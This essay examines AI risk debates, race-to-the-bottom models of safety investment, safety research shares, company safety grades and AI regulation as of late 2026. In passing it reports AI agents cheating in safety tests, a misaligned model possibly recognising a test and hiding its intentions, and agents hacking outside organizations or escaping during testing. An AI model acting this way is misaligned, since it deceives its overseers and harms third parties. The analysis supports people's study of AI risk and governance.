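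Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate warning signs with a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. They argue that if it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. The incidents of 2026 partly support their argument, since people discovered the agents' behavior and tightened the controls. But companies have released models that often cheat in Gray Swan's tests, so unreliable behavior doesn't always keep a system off the market.

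Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for systems whose failures are visible. Amodei warns that a misaligned model might recognize a safety test and hide its intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Today's tests can't show whether detection will improve faster than deception.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon surpasses people. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. Its central term is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

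Both groups consider AI a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They agree that if people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether that will happen. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

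The statement also shows that someone can rank misalignment low and still favor precautions against it. All five authors say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no such system should have enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about how long other controls will work. *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential.

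They also disagree about what will happen when AI automates AI research. *AI 2027* predicts very rapid progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as the need for real-world data, to slow it down. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is consistent with both views, because both predicted a moderate speedup from partial automation. A sharp acceleration as AI took over the last tasks that people still do would support *AI 2027*, while little acceleration even after those tasks were automated would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

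## Whether weak regulation and neglected safety work are major causes

A common claim across the commentators' rankings is that AI is dangerous largely because governments regulate it weakly and developers neglect safety work. Both conditions are drivers, so whether they are major causes depends on how much stronger rules or more safety work would lower the risk.

Weak regulation and neglected safety work are probably both causes of AI risk. Competition gives developers a reason to be less careful than they would like, and few binding rules stop them. But nobody has measured how much risk either one adds, and badly designed rules could increase some threats.

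### Why a developer might choose too little safety

As the Delphi study pointed out, a company that slows down to make its AI safer bears the loss, while other people get most of the benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies in this position. Each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest, and ignores harm to the public.

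*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simpler model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

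If two teams each have a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 1, nobody knows how skilled anyone is, and both choose a safety level of 0.8, either can gain by cutting corners. Lowering its safety level by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to the team because its AI has an 80% chance of working safely, so the gain is 0.008. The loss is the extra 0.01 of danger times the team's 50% chance of winning, or 0.005. Each team gains by cutting corners until both safety levels reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

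With five teams, each has a 20% chance of winning, so it loses only 0.002 from the same cut. The teams now keep cutting until their safety level is 0.2. In general, the safety level is the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
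| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

A close race is also more dangerous if the teams know one another's skill. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 1, if the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the safety level also falls from 0.3 to 0.1. For two teams, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when they know each other's skill.

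Adding competitors can lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, only unskilled teams take risks, and they rarely beat a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum skill of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator in their model. If a regulator required both teams in the first row of the table to keep their safety at 0.9, their scores would fall equally, so each would still have an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster would drop from 50% to 10%. If only one team moved to 0.9 and the other stayed at 0.5, the cautious team would win just 18% of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall only to about 43%.

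Gan gets a similar result from a more detailed model of the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. If only one company kept to the limit, the chance would fall to 57%.

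These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would put half of their computing power into research. With 25% in place of 75%, the common limit cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The limit is also extreme. In the 75% case, each company could spend only 0.06% of its computing power on research, which is closer to a halt than to ordinary regulation.

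### Whether people and companies behave this way

One experiment gives some support to the idea that rivalry encourages recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants for a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

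Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. Their opponent's behavior mattered more, as people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

This suggests that penalties for one reckless company may achieve less than rules that also restrain its rivals. The evidence is modest, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of rivalry only after their planned tests had found nothing. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

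Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI. Unsafe AI costs them money, so they will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. This seems realistic for harms that customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, but less so for a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

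Companies might slow down even without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. In the model, when the firms are equally advanced, both pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of what is known to be safe, but both race if it is far ahead, which is when the danger is greatest.

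### How much research is about safety

The share of AI research devoted to safety is small but has grown quickly. The counts below rely on different definitions of safety, so they don't form a single trend.

| Count | What it counted as safety | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory | Almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 2% in 2017–2022 |
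| *Whose Safety?* | AI safety papers, counted separately from AI ethics | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Work on the most advanced AI and on misalignment, without fairness, truthfulness or explainability | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |

The first row combines the figure in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) with the definition in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The second row comes from *Whose Safety?* (2026). The third comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a forum post for which a language model classified 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences based on their titles and abstracts. The post's 2026 figure covers only two of those conferences.

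The labels hide large differences between subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, nearly half were about interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally) or alignment training. Only 26 were about policy and governance, nine about controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and three about biological risks. Much research on these subjects appears outside the main conferences, so they may be less neglected than the figures suggest.

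Papers are also a poor measure of what companies do. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that leading developers rarely publish research that would make the most advanced models more capable. Safety may therefore be a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

Computing power would be a better measure. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to work on aligning superintelligent AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI broke this promise, and notes that it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes, without measuring it, that a developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. Bengio and his coauthors want at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

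Whether safety research is underfunded depends on how much danger extra work would remove, so a small share doesn't prove that it is. In the 2023 survey, 70% of AI researchers did want society to give it more priority. In the same paper, Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. But that model has only one company. In the model with three rivals, the companies respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. This makes it hard to separate neglected research from weak restraint on racing as causes.

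### The AI Safety Index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. They gave these grades, among others:

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
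| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety received the lowest grades of any area. The reviewers credited several companies with constructive attempts, such as Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its systems, but judged these attempts "entirely inadequate". They also doubted approaches that rely on detecting misbehavior, since detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

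The Index measures what companies do and publish, not how likely they are to cause a disaster. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, and several reviewers are well known for their concern about existential risk, so a different panel might have given higher grades.

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their AI became too dangerous, and some made pausing conditional on what competitors do. This finding depends less on the reviewers' standards, and it matches what the race models predict. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

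### What binds developers in December 2026

Developers of advanced AI do face some binding rules, but many of the newer American measures are voluntary.

| Measure | Binding? | What it asks of developers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Lawyers dispute whether it covers escapes during testing |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Mainly requires disclosure |
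| White House accord | No | Set up safety controls, internal teams, outside audits and board oversight | No penalties |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Let the government vet advanced models before release | Developers can decline |

The EU's powers are getting their first real test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on Euronews reporting, describes requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent to the two companies after their AI agents hacked outside organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute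 how far the law reaches.

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since accepted. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold board meetings on compliance by the same date. The list includes no deadline for finishing the audits.

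The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, even if audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54% as long as the race continued. If there were also a common limit on research, the chance would be 4%. The model doesn't cover other benefits of an audit, such as catching a badly isolated test environment.

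The quality of an audit depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could profit from stricter standards.

The June executive order gives the government up to a month to check advanced models for national security risks before release, according to Newsday (2026). State rules may also become weaker. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal for federal law to override state AI laws. The proposal had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July.

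None of the four measures in the table limits how fast companies may develop AI, so it is reasonable to call regulation weak if the main danger is a race. That doesn't show that a stricter law is the best alternative.

### The case against stricter rules, and the replies

The main political objection to regulation is that it would hold back innovation and help rivals. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). AI companies have made similar arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed some rules, including copyright rules, by warning that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. The companies have an interest in this argument, but it could still be correct.

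Rules in one country could let others catch up. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They conclude that the halt has to be global. A global halt would in principle prevent others from catching up, but it would be far harder to agree on and verify than a national law.

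Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why countries may feel forced to race. In their table illustrating the argument for racing, two countries that both hold back get 3 points each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they get 2 each. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

They reply that these payoffs leave out the risk that the winner could also lose control of its AI, and that being first may not bring lasting dominance. Suppose this lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country should then hold back if it expects its rival to do so, because 3 is more than 2.5, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. The outcome now depends on trust, so agreements and ways of checking compliance become much more valuable.

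Regulation could also entrench large companies. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. Having fewer competitors might reduce racing but increase the threat of power concentration. Cooperation between large companies carries a similar risk. Gan notes that regular meetings to set standards under the White House accord may raise competition concerns, and suggests that regulators distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices. Rules could also exempt small developers whose AI isn't especially dangerous.

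Delaying a model can also delay people who would use it for defense, such as by finding and fixing software flaws. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, partly solves this. Early access would help less against biological attacks, where defenses take longer to set up.

Another objection is that slowing AI could also slow alignment research, because researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to align them, and those systems may do some of the research. Some safety work also makes AI more capable. For example, alignment training can make a model better at following instructions, and so easier to sell. Gan finds that such spillovers make it harder to commit in advance to a fixed rule for dividing computing power.

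These points weaken the case for slowing everything equally, but they don't justify racing. A company can study its most advanced model for a year before building the next one. Research on containing AI or securing laboratories is less likely to speed up progress than research that makes AI more useful.

Mandatory insurance is one alternative to detailed rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would demand minimum safety measures because, unlike developers, they don't have to choose between safety research and staying ahead of competitors. The result would depend on who is legally liable and how the requirement is written. Insurance makes more sense for a disaster that costs $10 billion than for extinction.

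### Why drivers and threats need separate lists

Saeri and colleagues had experts rate governance failure and competitive dynamics alongside threats such as misalignment, so the same disaster could count under several entries.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose these are the chances of an existential catastrophe this century.

| Cause of the catastrophe | With weak rules | With strong rules |
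|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 6% | 3% |
| Misuse | 2% | 1% |
| Total | 8% | 4% |

Weak regulation adds 4 percentage points of risk. A single ranking would put misaligned AI first at 6%, weak regulation second at 4% and misuse third at 2%. These add up to 12%, although the total risk is 8%, because every catastrophe due to weak regulation is also due to misaligned AI or misuse. The ranking might also suggest that misalignment deserves attention before regulation, even though regulation could be the best way to reduce misalignment.

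Even in a separate list of drivers, the contributions won't necessarily add up to 100%. Gan attributes the danger from racing to two causes, competition for a commercial prize and each company's failure to count the harm to the others. Removing only the competition would close 91% of the gap between racing and a common limit. Only making each company count all the harm it causes would close 61%. These add up to 152% because some of the same catastrophes would be prevented by either change.

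Weak regulation can be a major cause of AI risk without being a separate threat. For causes like this, it is useful to estimate how much changing them would reduce the total risk, and to compare that with what the change would cost.

### What would show that regulation lowers risk

Researchers can't compare extinction rates in regulated and unregulated worlds, but they can check whether rules change things that probably affect the risk, such as how long companies test their models, how often AI agents break into other systems, and whether companies delay a release after a bad result.

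Comparing AI companies by the laws of their home countries can mislead. Mistral, a French company, came last in the AI Safety Index even though the EU has some of the strictest AI laws. But the reviewers' evidence ended two months before August 2026, when the EU could first enforce its rules on advanced models, and those rules also apply to American companies that sell AI in Europe. A better study would follow the same companies before and after that date, and compare the models they offer in Europe with any they don't offer there.

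Reported incidents are also a poor measure on their own. A law that requires companies to report accidents may double the number on record while making accidents rarer. Independent tests that are the same for every model, such as Gray Swan's, would avoid this problem. But they couldn't separate the effect of a law from that of better training methods introduced at the same time, unless some comparable developers weren't subject to the law.

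Audits would be easier to study. A regulator could choose at random which models get a thorough outside audit, then have a second team test every model without knowing which had been audited. If the audited models had fewer serious faults at release, that would be good evidence that audits work. Researchers would also need to check whether developers had moved risky work to countries or projects outside the rules, and whether audit delays had led competitors to speed up.
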